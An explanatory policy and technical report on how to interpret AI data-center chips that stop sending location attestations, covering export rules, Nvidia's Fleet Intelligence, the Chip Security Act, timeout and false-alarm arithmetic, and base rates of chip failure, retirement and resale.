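# Interpreting AI chips that stop attesting their location

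## The silent chip and its four explanations

AI chips are data-center processors for training and running AI models. Recent ones carry a serial number and a secret cryptographic key, which the chip can use to sign a reply that proves its identity to a distant computer. Engineers call this reply an attestation. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced a tool in 2025 that collects attestations from its customers' data centers. Some researchers and members of the US Congress want similar checks to show whether exported chips stay where the US government allows them. A silent chip is one that has attested before but no longer does.

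A hypothetical cloud company near Kuala Lumpur runs a server with eight Nvidia chips. Yesterday all eight returned valid replies, but today only seven did. The network link evidently works, since those seven used it, so something has happened to the eighth chip in particular.

The owner may have scrapped the chip because it failed or a newer model replaced it. The owner may have powered it off and left it in the rack or stored it as a spare. Someone may have moved it to an air-gapped site, where computers have no connection to outside networks, so it computes normally but cannot answer a challenge from outside. Or someone may have diverted it to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow. In all four cases, the checker's record shows that a challenge went out and no valid reply came back.

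The four labels can overlap because "scrapped" and "powered off" describe the chip's physical condition, "air-gapped" describes its connection, and "diverted" describes its legal standing. These categories are only an aid to reasoning, and export rules do not use them, but combining physical condition with legal standing shows which situations a silent chip could be in.

| Condition of the chip | Within its authorization | Diverted |
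|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | A disposal firm has shredded it | It failed after reaching a forbidden buyer, who broke it up for parts |
| Intact, without power | It is a spare, or on a repair bench, or awaiting installation by a lawful new owner | It is in a crate on its way to a forbidden buyer |
| Running, but not replying | It works in an approved air-gapped site, or its owner has removed the reporting software | It works in a forbidden buyer's data center, cut off from outside networks |

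The bottom right cell worries export officials most. A forbidden buyer has good reason to keep a chip offline, since a signed reply from the wrong distance could expose the diversion, and a chip can train a model without an internet connection. Finding that a silent chip runs in an air-gapped site therefore doesn't show whether it was diverted unless someone also establishes whose site it is.

A board that an owner writes off may have only one failed component. If the owner sells it as scrap and the buyer repairs it and ships it to a forbidden user, the owner's books correctly show a scrapped board while the chip is in use abroad. The explanation for a chip's silence can also change over time. A chip that spent its first silent month in a storeroom may leave the country in the second.

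Repair returns and lawful resale belong in the middle row, at least at first. A faulty board goes back to the manufacturer, which may send a different one in exchange. The owner then has as many chips as before, but the old identity may never attest again. After a resale the key stays in the chip, so the chip will attest again if the new owner connects it and enrolls it in the same checks. Otherwise it stays silent for good, even though the sale was lawful.

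### Why anyone asks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which AI chips need an export license, and for which destinations and users. Its latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule extends license requirements, with exceptions, to advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. It also requires a license for chips going to any data center, anywhere in the world, that sells more than a certain amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China and some other countries.

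Whether a chip counts as diverted depends on its paperwork as well as its location. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. So a chip may be in China lawfully or in Malaysia unlawfully. Someone can even break the rules using a chip that has neither moved nor stopped attesting its location, since, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out, an accelerator's location does not establish who is using its computing power.

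Physical smuggling follows a fairly regular route. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) think tank, described it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor legally imports chips into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them and re-exports them to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

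That route limits what can be inferred from silence. Chips that leave for China straight from a distributor's warehouse have probably never attested, so they cannot stop attesting. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) similarly notes that location checks give limited visibility during shipping and warehousing, before anyone installs the chips. The diverted chips that go silent are those that an owner installed, connected and had checked at least once before they moved.

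### How a chip attests

In Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, a small program on the server, called the agent, requests measurements of firmware and configuration from the chip. The chip signs them with its stored certificate, which traces back to Nvidia. The agent then sends the signed evidence to an Nvidia service, which compares it with reference values from when Nvidia built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia says these checks run daily or on demand.

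A valid result shows that a particular genuine chip replied and that its firmware is unaltered. This is true only while the chip's key stays secret, because anyone who extracted the key could use another device to impersonate the chip. Attestation also depends on software and a network connection outside the chip. If the software agent crashes, the owner uninstalls it or a firewall blocks it, no evidence arrives, even though the chip may be running as before.

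The signature carries no information about place. For that, most proposals time the reply. A landmark server, a trusted machine at a known address, sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed answer takes to come back. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the signal spent at most half of that going one way, so the chip's greatest possible distance *D* in kilometers is

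D = 200 × t / 2 = 100 × t

A round trip of 1 ms therefore means the chip is at most 100 km from the landmark. If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, that rules out Singapore, which is about 300 km away. A round trip of 3 ms would raise the limit to 300 km, about the distance to Singapore.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne, describes this calculation and its weak points. The holder of a chip can easily slow a reply, which makes the circle larger and the result less precise. To shrink the circle below the true distance, the holder would need a signal faster than light in fiber, such as a radio link. A cautious checker can allow for this by using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, so that a 1 ms round trip means the chip is at most 150 km away. No signal can beat that limit, but a nearby chip can fail to reply fast enough even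 without deliberate delay. Based on some experiments with real network delays, IAPS expects that this might happen in more than half of cases.

Internet routes add delays that have little to do with distance. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, and 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. For a 356 ms round trip, the formula gives a circle with a radius of 35,600 km. No two points on the Earth's surface are more than about 20,000 km apart, so such a reply confirms that the chip exists but doesn't rule out any location.

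If the chip doesn't reply, there is no *t* from which to calculate a circle. The previous day's circle soon stops being useful, because a cargo plane flying at 800 km an hour can cover 19,200 km in a day, nearly the distance from Kuala Lumpur to the opposite side of the Earth.

### What a registry adds

Someone has to notice a missing reply and know whom to ask about it, and a chip registry would make both possible. IAPS describes it as a record that might hold each chip's unique identifier, the company that bought it, and the site or country where it is deployed. An official could use the registry to see that the eighth chip in the server near Kuala Lumpur should have answered, who owns it, and whether the same owner has other silent chips. A checker without a registry could list the identities of chips that have stopped replying but could not connect them to a declared site.

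IAPS compares the idea with the blocklists of stolen phones that mobile networks keep. Every phone has a unique number, and a network can refuse to connect a phone whose number is listed. AI chips are harder to control this way because they keep most of their value offline, whereas a phone that never joins a network is hardly worth stealing.

Resale is the hardest case for the registry, because the record becomes wrong if nobody updates it when a chip changes hands. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends that a single body know each chip's intended location and verify it even after several changes of owner. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. This would make many resales easy to recognize, if sellers report them.

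### What exists at the end of 2026

Fleet Intelligence is the nearest thing to a working system. When Nvidia described it in December 2025, it was an optional service that customers would install themselves, mainly to monitor temperatures, power use and faults. Nvidia stressed that the software could only read data and that its chips contained no tracking hardware or kill switches. The tool became generally available for free in May 2026.

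On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some AI-focused cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that BIS audits could verify which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, and that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-center chips by Nvidia's count. The announcement came amid congressional anger over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

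The figure of 100,000 probably overstates how many chips can fall silent in the strict sense. Fleet Intelligence accepts Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the widely used H100, but supports attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The tool receives operating data from Hopper chips but no signed proof of identity. This is a limit of the tool rather than the hardware, since developers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on H100s, according to Transformer.

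How the tool establishes location is less clear. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it combines server data with communication delays, while TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not specified what method it will use in audits or when the requirement takes effect. While the tool was optional, a chip could go silent because its owner had removed the tool, for any reason or none. Once the tool becomes a condition of doing business, removing it breaks a commitment, but Nvidia has not disclosed any enforcement procedure or penalty, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

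### The Chip Security Act

Legislation may go further. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version on March 26, 2026. FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025), records the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote.

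The committee's version is looser. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions. The deadline is now one year, and the required "chip security mechanism" may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic audits at the buyer's site and ping-based location checks would both count, and Commerce would choose the mechanism. BIS would receive a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. The bill would also permit, but not require, a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, which would effectively be a registry.

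If Commerce chose audits alone, the law could be in full force without any chip attesting its location, so there would be no silence to interpret. Under a ping-based rule, every missed reply would need an explanation.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But according to Infobae's account of an MIT Technology Review report, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives told him in private technical talks that they could do it, though they never put that in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his version.

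By autumn the bill's best chance was inclusion in the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress passes nearly every year. Lau and colleagues report that in November lawmakers circulated revised language for it that included provisions from the Chip Security Act. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On that date lawmakers were still trying to include the measures in the final package, and the Chip Security Act was not law.

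### How the literature treats silence

Most of the technical work concerns false replies. IAPS examines how an adversary might add delay, remove it, vary it between landmarks, or take over a landmark. It also estimates that renting a private fiber line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Preventing a reply, by contrast, costs nothing. IAPS names blocking as a form of attack alongside spoofing, but the delay attacks it analyzes all assume that some reply comes back.

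The policy proposals treat anomalies as a reason to investigate further. Avellar suggests delay-based checks as a first line of detection, with video or on-site inspections when something seems wrong. CSET values location verification for the leads it generates, but warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. Under either proposal, a silent chip is a lead, and the strength of that lead depends on how often chips go silent for innocent reasons.

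IAPS comes closest to addressing this case. It lists finding chips that behave suspiciously as one use of location verification, and its examples include chips that have never reported a location, chips that report an impossible one, such as the middle of an ocean, and chips that have stopped reporting. An impossible location points to manipulation almost by definition, but a chip that has stopped reporting may simply have been unplugged. IAPS lists both without giving a waiting period or a method for telling a shredded chip from a smuggled one.

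## When a missed check becomes an alarm

The attestation timeout is how long a checker waits for a reply to its challenge before treating the chip as silent. A short timeout leads investigators to chase chips that are only restarting, while a longer one gives a smuggler more time. The right length depends on how checks fail in ordinary use.

### One check, step by step

Suppose a landmark server checks one of the eight chips in the server near Kuala Lumpur. The landmark generates a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and sends it to the chip as the challenge. The chip signs a message containing the nonce and sends it back. Nobody could have known the number in advance, so the chip must have signed the message after the landmark generated the nonce, and a recording of last week's reply would contain the wrong number.

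*RFC 9334*, a general architecture for remote attestation published in 2023 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, describes three ways to establish that a reply is fresh. The device can add a signed timestamp, which requires a clock that the checker trusts. It can sign a nonce, a one-time number sent by the checker, which requires no clock on the device, but the checker must remember each number it has sent. Or a central server can send every participant the same identifier, replace it periodically, and have devices include the latest one in their replies. If an attacker stops new identifiers from reaching one device, its replies stay out of date, so a chip could answer every day and still be counted as not responding. Nonces are the common choice today, according to *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols*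 (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026).

The challenge may never reach the chip because the landmark is down, the site has lost its connection, or a firewall blocks the message. In a short design outline that builds on its 2024 report, IAPS notes that standard firewalls typically block pings from outside. In that design, the chip's side therefore opens an encrypted connection to one landmark. That landmark passes the chip's address to others nearby, and each of them connects and takes its own measurements. If a firewall permitted the first connection but blocked the later ones, the checker would know that the chip is running but not where it is.

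If the challenge does arrive, the chip needs power and a working driver, the software through which the host computer controls it, to reply. Most AI chips cannot communicate over a network themselves, so the host's ordinary processor relays the messages. The chip must sign its own replies, because a host that could sign them could answer for a chip that had been moved. A crashed host or a removed software agent stops all eight chips from replying. Since the other seven replied, the likely causes are a fault in the eighth chip or its driver, a problem with its certificate, or its removal.

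In the IAPS design, each landmark measures the round-trip time to the chip several times, typically 20, and keeps the shortest result, because congestion can only lengthen a round trip. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a restricted location whenever the delay fails to rule that out. IAPS would set a maximum delay, and the system would recheck any chip that exceeds it.

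Finally, the checker verifies the signature and records the result. It has to validate every certificate in the chain from the chip to an authority it trusts, and check whether the issuer has revoked any of them. An expired certificate anywhere in the chain makes a reply invalid, even if the chip is in its rack and working. Recording every failure as "missed" would make an expired certificate look the same as a stolen chip, so a useful record would distinguish at least four failures: no connection, a connection without a signature, a signature that failed verification, and a valid signature that came too slowly.

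Even a valid reply soon goes out of date. The IETF leaves the maximum age of a result to each checker's policy, and warns that a device's state can change immediately after it replies. The measurements in a reply may also be older than the signature, for instance if the device took them at startup and stored them.

Under the IETF architecture, a service does not trust a device until it has an acceptable attestation result. This works well for controlling access to a network, where turning away a compliant laptop delays its owner by a few minutes. But the architecture also distinguishes a result that shows non-compliance from the absence of a result. When an export official's last valid result for a chip has expired, the official has no current result and knows only that the chip's status is unknown.

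### Why waiting longer never settles it

Computer scientists faced this problem long before anyone proposed tracking AI chips. When several computers work together on a task, each has to detect which of the others have stopped working, and usually its only evidence is whether their messages arrive. Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), studied systems with no upper limit on how long a message may take, where no computer can reliably determine whether another has crashed or is only "very slow".

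A missed reply doesn't prove that a machine has crashed, because the reply may only be late. If the checker declares a machine dead after ten seconds, the machine may have crashed, or its reply may be due in the eleventh second. The checker has observed exactly the same thing in both cases. Waiting a minute doesn't solve the problem, because the reply could arrive in the sixty-first second. If the network never lost messages and always delivered them within five seconds, silence after five seconds would prove a crash.

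Internet messages usually arrive within seconds or not at all, so packet delays matter little here. The longer delays come from what people do with the chips. A spare chip may sit in a storeroom for eight months, and nobody can put an upper limit on that time. The chip problem is also harder than the one in the theory, because even a perfect crash detector would only separate machines that will answer later from machines that never will. The second group would include both shredded chips and chips running permanently in a forbidden data center.

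Chandra and Toueg responded by accepting detectors that make mistakes and describing their quality with two properties. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every crashed machine, and accuracy limits how often it suspects working ones. A detector can easily achieve either one alone, by suspecting every machine or by suspecting none. For chips, accuracy is the harder property to achieve. Completeness needs little more than a finite timeout, which any chip that stops replying for good will exceed, unless someone has extracted its key and answers in its place.

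In one practical method, each computer regularly announces that it is alive. If an announcement is late, the other computers add the sender to a list of suspects. If the announcement then arrives, they remove the sender from the list and allow it more time in future. *A literature review of failure detection* surveys later techniques, which estimate the best timeout from changing network conditions.

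A regulator should be careful about adopting timeouts that lengthen after harmless outages. The theory behind them deals with machines that break, but a chip's owner may have reasons to mislead. An owner could stage a few harmless outages to get a longer timeout, then use it to move chips. A fixed maximum timeout would limit how long the owner has to do this.

Wrong suspicions also need to do little harm. Chandra and Toueg require that a working computer be able to carry on normally even if all the others wrongly believe it has crashed. They contrast this with an older system called Isis, which forced a wrongly suspected computer to shut down, so that its detector appeared never to be wrong. Proposals to disable chips after failed checks, or to give them licenses that expire without renewal, come closer to Isis. IAPS says such measures should wait until the verification system has been thoroughly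 validated.

### The arithmetic of a timeout

In *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (2002), Chen, Toueg and Aguilera proposed measuring a detector by how fast it detects real failures and how well it avoids false alarms. Both can be calculated for a simple, hypothetical rule.

Suppose a checker challenges *N* chips once a day, and each has a probability *p* of missing a check for an innocent reason. If misses are independent, meaning that one miss makes another neither more nor less likely, and the rule is to raise an alarm after *k* misses in a row, then

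false alarms per day ≈ N × pᵏ

This example assumes 100,000 chips, roughly the number that Nvidia says its tool covers, and a *p* of 1%, which was chosen for easy arithmetic and is not a measured failure rate.

| Misses in a row before an alarm | False alarms per day | False alarms per year | Longest a missing chip goes unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 365,000 | 1 day |
| 2 | 10 | 3,650 | 2 days |
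| 3 | 0.1 | about 37 | 3 days |
| 4 | 0.001 | about 0.4 | 4 days |

Each extra day of waiting before raising an alarm cuts false alarms by a factor of 100. If smugglers removed one chip a week, raising an alarm after a single missed check would leave investigators to find that chip among about 7,000 false alarms a week. Waiting for three missed checks would reduce the false alarms to fewer than one a week.

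The three-miss rule delays the alarm by about three days. That is enough time to fly a chip almost anywhere, so the alarm can start an investigation but will rarely stop a shipment. An alarm after one day would be little better at stopping shipments, which is an argument for accepting the longer wait.

More frequent checks ease the dilemma for brief faults such as lost packets, but they do little about faults that last longer than the interval between checks. If checks are hourly, three misses in a row take three hours, and the formula gives 2.4 false alarms a day with the same 1% chance of a miss per check. But that figure holds only if misses are unrelated, and an engineer who takes a server down for four hours to update its software will cause three or four in a row.

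The fraction of time that a detector is right can also mislead. A rule that wrongly lists a working chip as silent for four days in a row out of every 16 is right 75% of the time, and so is a rule that does so for one day in every four. But the second rule raises four times as many alarms, and someone has to look into each.

### When misses come together

The figure of 0.1 false alarms a day depends almost entirely on the assumption that faults are independent, and real faults are not. A chip with a broken power connector today will probably still have one tomorrow.

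The result changes if 1% of the chips in the example, or 1,000, are still missing on any given day but only half of them return by the next day. About 500 chips then return each day and 500 others begin to miss. Of the chips that begin to miss, 250 miss a second check and 125 miss a third. The three-miss rule now gives about 125 false alarms a day, more than a thousand times as many as before, although the daily miss rate has not changed. To get back to roughly 0.1 a day, the checker would have to wait for 13 misses in a row.

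A regulator choosing a timeout needs to know how long chips stop attesting for innocent reasons, and the share of chips not attesting on an average day is a poor guide to that. O'Gara and colleagues list reducing false positives as an open research question for location verification in general.

Faults also affect many chips at once. If a site with 10,000 chips loses its connection for four days, every chip there misses four daily checks, and the checker gets 10,000 alarms on the third day. At the independent model's rate of 0.1 alarms a day, that many would take about 274 years. A five-day timeout would have prevented these alarms, but not those from a six-day outage.

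A sensible checker would combine the 10,000 alarms into one and telephone the site. But a dishonest owner could remove chips during the outage without being noticed, since all the other chips are missing checks too. Suppose that when the connection returns, 9,700 chips answer the first check. Ordinary misses, at 1%, would explain about 100 of the 300 that didn't answer. The other 200 may have failed to restart, which happens when equipment loses power, or someone may have removed them. If the checker paused its timers during the outage and restarted them on the fifth day, the three-miss rule would flag these chips on the seventh.

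### Reading the pattern

Which chips go silent together helps identify the cause, because chips share equipment. One silent chip in a working server suggests that the chip is faulty or has been removed. If all eight chips in a server go silent, a problem with the host computer or its software is more likely. If a whole rack goes silent, it may have lost its power supply or network switch. Silence across a whole site suggests an outage, a new firewall rule or an owner who has stopped cooperating. If chips belonging to many unrelated owners go silent within the same hour, the cause is probably a fault in the checker's own systems or an attack on its servers. IAPS notes that most attacks of that kind last only hours, so a timeout of a few days would outlast them. If chips from one production batch all fail on the same date at different sites, their certificates may have expired together.

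None of these patterns rules out diversion, because smugglers can take a single chip or a full rack, and an owner can ship an entire data center's worth of equipment abroad. But the checker can use the pattern to decide which innocent explanation to test first, and some are quick to test. For instance, if the whole rack lost power, its network switch should have stopped responding in the same minute as the chips.

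Gradual removal is harder to detect. At the 10,000-chip site, again assuming that half of the missing chips come back each day, the three-miss rule produces about 12.5 false alarms on an average day. If the owner secretly removes two chips daily, the average rises to 14.5 alarms. Nobody would notice this from one day to the next, since chance alone commonly moves the count by three or four. Over 30 days, the expected total rises from 375 to 435. If faults in different chips are independent, chance moves the monthly total by only about 19 in either direction, so the loss would be fairly conspicuous. Removing only ten chips a month would add about ten alarms, which is well within that variation.

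Counting silent chips by owner and by seller, as well as individually, can reveal removals spread across many sites. If someone spread removals over twenty sites, nothing would look unusual at any of them, but the owner's total of silent chips would still grow. IAPS expects that regulators would rather monitor groups of chips with the same buyer or shipping company than individual chips.

A chip's last replies before it went silent can also help explain the silence. If a chip answered in about 2 ms for a year, then took 9 ms for two days before it stopped answering, someone may have moved it and briefly reconnected it. IAPS treats a sudden change in response time as a possible sign of movement, but notes that changes to a data center's connections can also change response times. If the other chips at the site slowed down on the same day, a network change is the better explanation.

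### A signed last message

Many missed checks have planned causes that the owner knows about in advance, such as server maintenance or moving a rack to another building. IAPS's outline would require owners to report events such as resale and decommissioning. A hypothetical addition would have the chip sign a last message before any planned shutdown.

A signed shutdown notice could work like an ordinary check. The owner's software would announce the shutdown, and the checker would send a nonce. The chip would then sign the nonce together with its identity, the owner's stated reason and its expected return date. Landmark servers could time this exchange, which would give a final limit on the chip's distance. Without the nonce, an owner could collect a signed notice in January and submit it in June, after the chip had gone.

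A signed message announcing a shutdown would prove that the chip was working when the owner announced it, which rules out the possibility that the chip had already failed and somebody discarded it. The message would reveal little about what happened next, because the owner supplies the reason for the shutdown and the chip's signature shows only that the chip signed those words, not that they are true. A smuggler could send a valid last message giving "maintenance" as the reason and put the chip in a crate an hour later.

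The main benefit would be fewer alarms to investigate. If planned shutdowns caused 800 of the 1,000 daily misses in the example and each came with a signed message, 200 unexplained misses would remain. The checker could also hold the owner to a return date. If a chip was due back on Monday and is still missing on Thursday, the owner has broken a specific commitment, which is easier to ask about than an unexplained gap.

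The absence of a last message is weaker evidence than it may appear. A chip cannot sign one if its power supply burns out or its building loses electricity. A chip that a thief pulls from the rack would also disappear without a message, while an owner who diverts chips has a strong reason to send one.

### Chips that never began

A timeout runs from a chip's last valid reply, so it cannot start for chips that smugglers ship onward before anyone installs them. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export.

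US authorities secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of AI chips that they considered likely to be diverted to China, according to a Reuters report relayed in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Unlike attestation, a tracker can follow a shipment while the chips have no power. But the authorities tracked only those shipments, and a tracker in the packaging no longer shows where the chips are once someone unpacks them.

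A registry could cover more of the gap by setting a deadline for the first check. The manufacturer or exporter would register each chip before shipping it, and the buyer would have, say, 90 days after delivery to connect it. The registry would list chips that missed the deadline separately from chips that had replied and then stopped. A chip might innocently miss the deadline because its building is unfinished, its power connection is delayed, or a distributor has not yet sold it. The checker would have no earlier location, response times or neighboring chips to compare. Detecting a diversion would also take far longer, since a chip diverted on the day of delivery would not become overdue for three months.

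Some chips would belong on neither list. Those sold before any such requirement existed were never due for a first check, and Hopper chips such as the H100 cannot currently attest through Nvidia's tool. If a registry counted them as overdue, they could easily outnumber the diverted chips.

A smuggler who knew the rules would prefer to divert chips before their first check. Removing an installed chip interrupts its daily record and triggers an alarm within days, but diverting a chip still in its box triggers no alarm because it has no record yet. A strict timeout for installed chips, without a deadline for new ones to complete their first check, would probably lead smugglers to divert more chips from warehouses.

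## How often chips fall silent, and why

An investigator who gets an alarm about a silent chip needs to know how many chips fall silent in an ordinary year, and why. If 10,000 chips fall silent in a year and smugglers took 100 of them, there is a 1% chance that smugglers took any given silent chip, before the investigator looks at other evidence. If only 200 fall silent and smugglers took 100, the chance is 50%. Statisticians call this starting probability the base rate.

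Researchers have measured how often AI chips fail and estimated how many are smuggled. This section's rates for storage and retirement are assumptions.

### Failures and replacements

The replacement rate that policy researchers cite comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Story of Two GPUs*, followed its 608 H100 chips for 146 days and its 448 A100s, the previous generation, for 895 days. In that time the operators replaced four A100s that would not start and two H100s with memory faults that the chips' own repair mechanism could not fix. Counting one chip in service for one year as a chip-year, the rate is

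A100: 448 × 895 / 365 ≈ 1,099 chip-years

H100: 608 × 146 / 365 ≈ 243 chip-years

Replacements: 6 / 1,342 ≈ 0.45% a year

Avellar cites the same 0.45%. The arithmetic is right, but the figure rests on only six replacements. If replacements happen independently, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.16% to 0.97%. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, that would mean about 160 to 970 replacements a year, with a central estimate of 450.

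Delta's chips also ran under fairly gentle conditions, with liquid cooling and average utilization of 41% to 51%. The count leaves out the testing period before regular operation, when errors were nearly ten times as frequent and the operators replaced hardware. Delta's H100s share a module with an ordinary processor, so separately mounted H100s may fail at a different rate. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025), which covers 10,693 chips of the A100's generation at three supercomputers, warns that a single cluster's hardware settings and workloads can bias its error data.

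Failures look far more common in a large training cluster. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, chip failures interrupted training 148 times and memory failures another 72 times, according to 3DTested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*. That is about 9 interruptions per 100 chips a year, or 20 times Delta's replacement rate. But a chip that interrupts a training job may work again after a restart. Delta logged 16,642 critical errors but only six replacements. If one in ten of Meta's interruptions had led to a replacement, its replacement rate would have been 0.9% a year, near the top of Delta's range.

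Most failures therefore cause short silences. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the Delta study, describes one A100 fault that put a server out of service for 23 hours and an H100 fault that took two minutes to clear. On average, each server was unavailable for nine or ten minutes a day, or 0.6% to 0.7% of the time, which is close to the 1% of missed checks assumed in the timeout arithmetic. A chip would miss at most one daily check during a 23-hour outage, so the outage would not trigger a three-miss rule.

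If a server's software loses contact with one chip, the server's other chips may keep responding, so the fault would look just like the silent chip near Kuala Lumpur. Software on Delta's servers lost contact with an A100 ten times in 1,099 chip-years, a rate that would mean about 900 such errors a year in a fleet of 100,000 chips. The error often comes from a loose connection between the chip and the server's main board. Delta's H100s had no such errors during their shorter period.

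### What a warranty return does to the record

Suppose the eighth chip fails to start and its owner sends the board back to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer repairs the board without changing the processor, the chip resumes attesting under the same identity. If the manufacturer sends a different board, the old identity never attests again.

The registry should then close the old entry, open a new one and link the two. If the owner only adds the new chip, the registry will list nine chips for a server that holds eight, one of them silent. With 450 exchanges a year and no closed entries, a fleet that always has 100,000 working chips would have 102,250 identities on record after five years. Exchanging a board that carries several chips would leave even more silent entries, because one fault would silence every identity on the board.

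An owner who has sold a chip to a smuggler could claim to have returned it under warranty. The manufacturer's receiving records would be a good test of that claim. An Nvidia spokesman says the company provides no support or repairs for restricted products (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). A diverted chip therefore shouldn't come back through the warranty system, and any board Nvidia has received is no longer with a forbidden buyer.

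The manufacturer still has to confirm that it received the right chip. Avellar warns that someone could remove a chip's serial number and attach it to another chip. Asking the chip to sign a challenge would expose the swap, but four of the six chips that Delta replaced could not start, so they could not sign. For those, the manufacturer would have to rely on physical markings and its own production records.

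A returned chip may also start replying again under another owner. If the manufacturer repairs it a few months later and sends it to a customer in a different country, it will reply from there with its old identity. Unless the manufacturer reports this, the lawfully repaired chip would look like a smuggled one that someone had carelessly connected to the internet.

### Chips that are switched off

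New chips waiting for a building or a power connection don't count as silent, because they have never attested. A power shortage increases the number of silent chips only when an owner removes working chips before their next site is ready.

Spare chips probably add fewer silent chips than their total number suggests. Cui and colleagues projected that a large cluster would need about 5% extra capacity to keep its jobs available 99.9% of the time. For 100,000 chips, that would be 5,000 spares. But these spares have to take over when a server goes down, so most of them should be switched on and attesting. An owner who wanted replacements for a year's broken chips would need only about 450 on a shelf.

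Temporary closures are easier to recognize. If a university shut its computer room for two weeks over a holiday, its chips would exceed a three-day timeout, but they would have a known return date. If they resumed attesting on that date, the investigator would have little left to explain.

Insolvency is harder because it silences chips in large batches and may keep them off for months while administrators look for a buyer. Suppose 20 companies each own 5,000 chips, and each company has a 2% chance of failing in a given year. The average is 2,000 silenced chips a year, but that is a poor forecast for any single year. There is about a two-thirds chance that no company fails, and if any do, at least 5,000 chips fall silent.

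The case of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer under US scrutiny, shows how unused stock and diversion can be confused. According to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, includes the missing 50,000 or so in its list of alleged diversions, but its model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled. Unused chips in storage could produce the same gap.

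### Retirement and resale

In a fleet of constant size with an even mix of ages, the number of chips that owners retire each year is

retirements per year = N / L

where *N* is the number of chips and *L* is their service life in years. For 100,000 chips with a service life of five years, that is 20,000 a year, more than 40 times the number of replacements. With a four-year life it rises to 25,000, and with a six-year life it falls to about 16,700. These service lives are assumptions.

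Owners probably retire most chips while they still work, because newer chips do more computing with the same power and space. Cui and colleagues found no clear trend in error rates during Delta's two and a half years of regular operation. At 0.45% a year, operators would replace only about 2% of chips in five years.

Retired chips can still find buyers. Epoch AI estimates that about 83% of the chips smuggled to China in 2024 were H100s or the closely related H200s, which leaves roughly a sixth for older models, mainly the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. If smugglers still wanted a four-year-old design, lawful buyers may have wanted it too. Maruccia reports that Nvidia's spokesman said the company tracks sales of older accelerators on secondary markets. If that tracking is thorough, Nvidia could use its records to explain why many chips fall silent after a sale.

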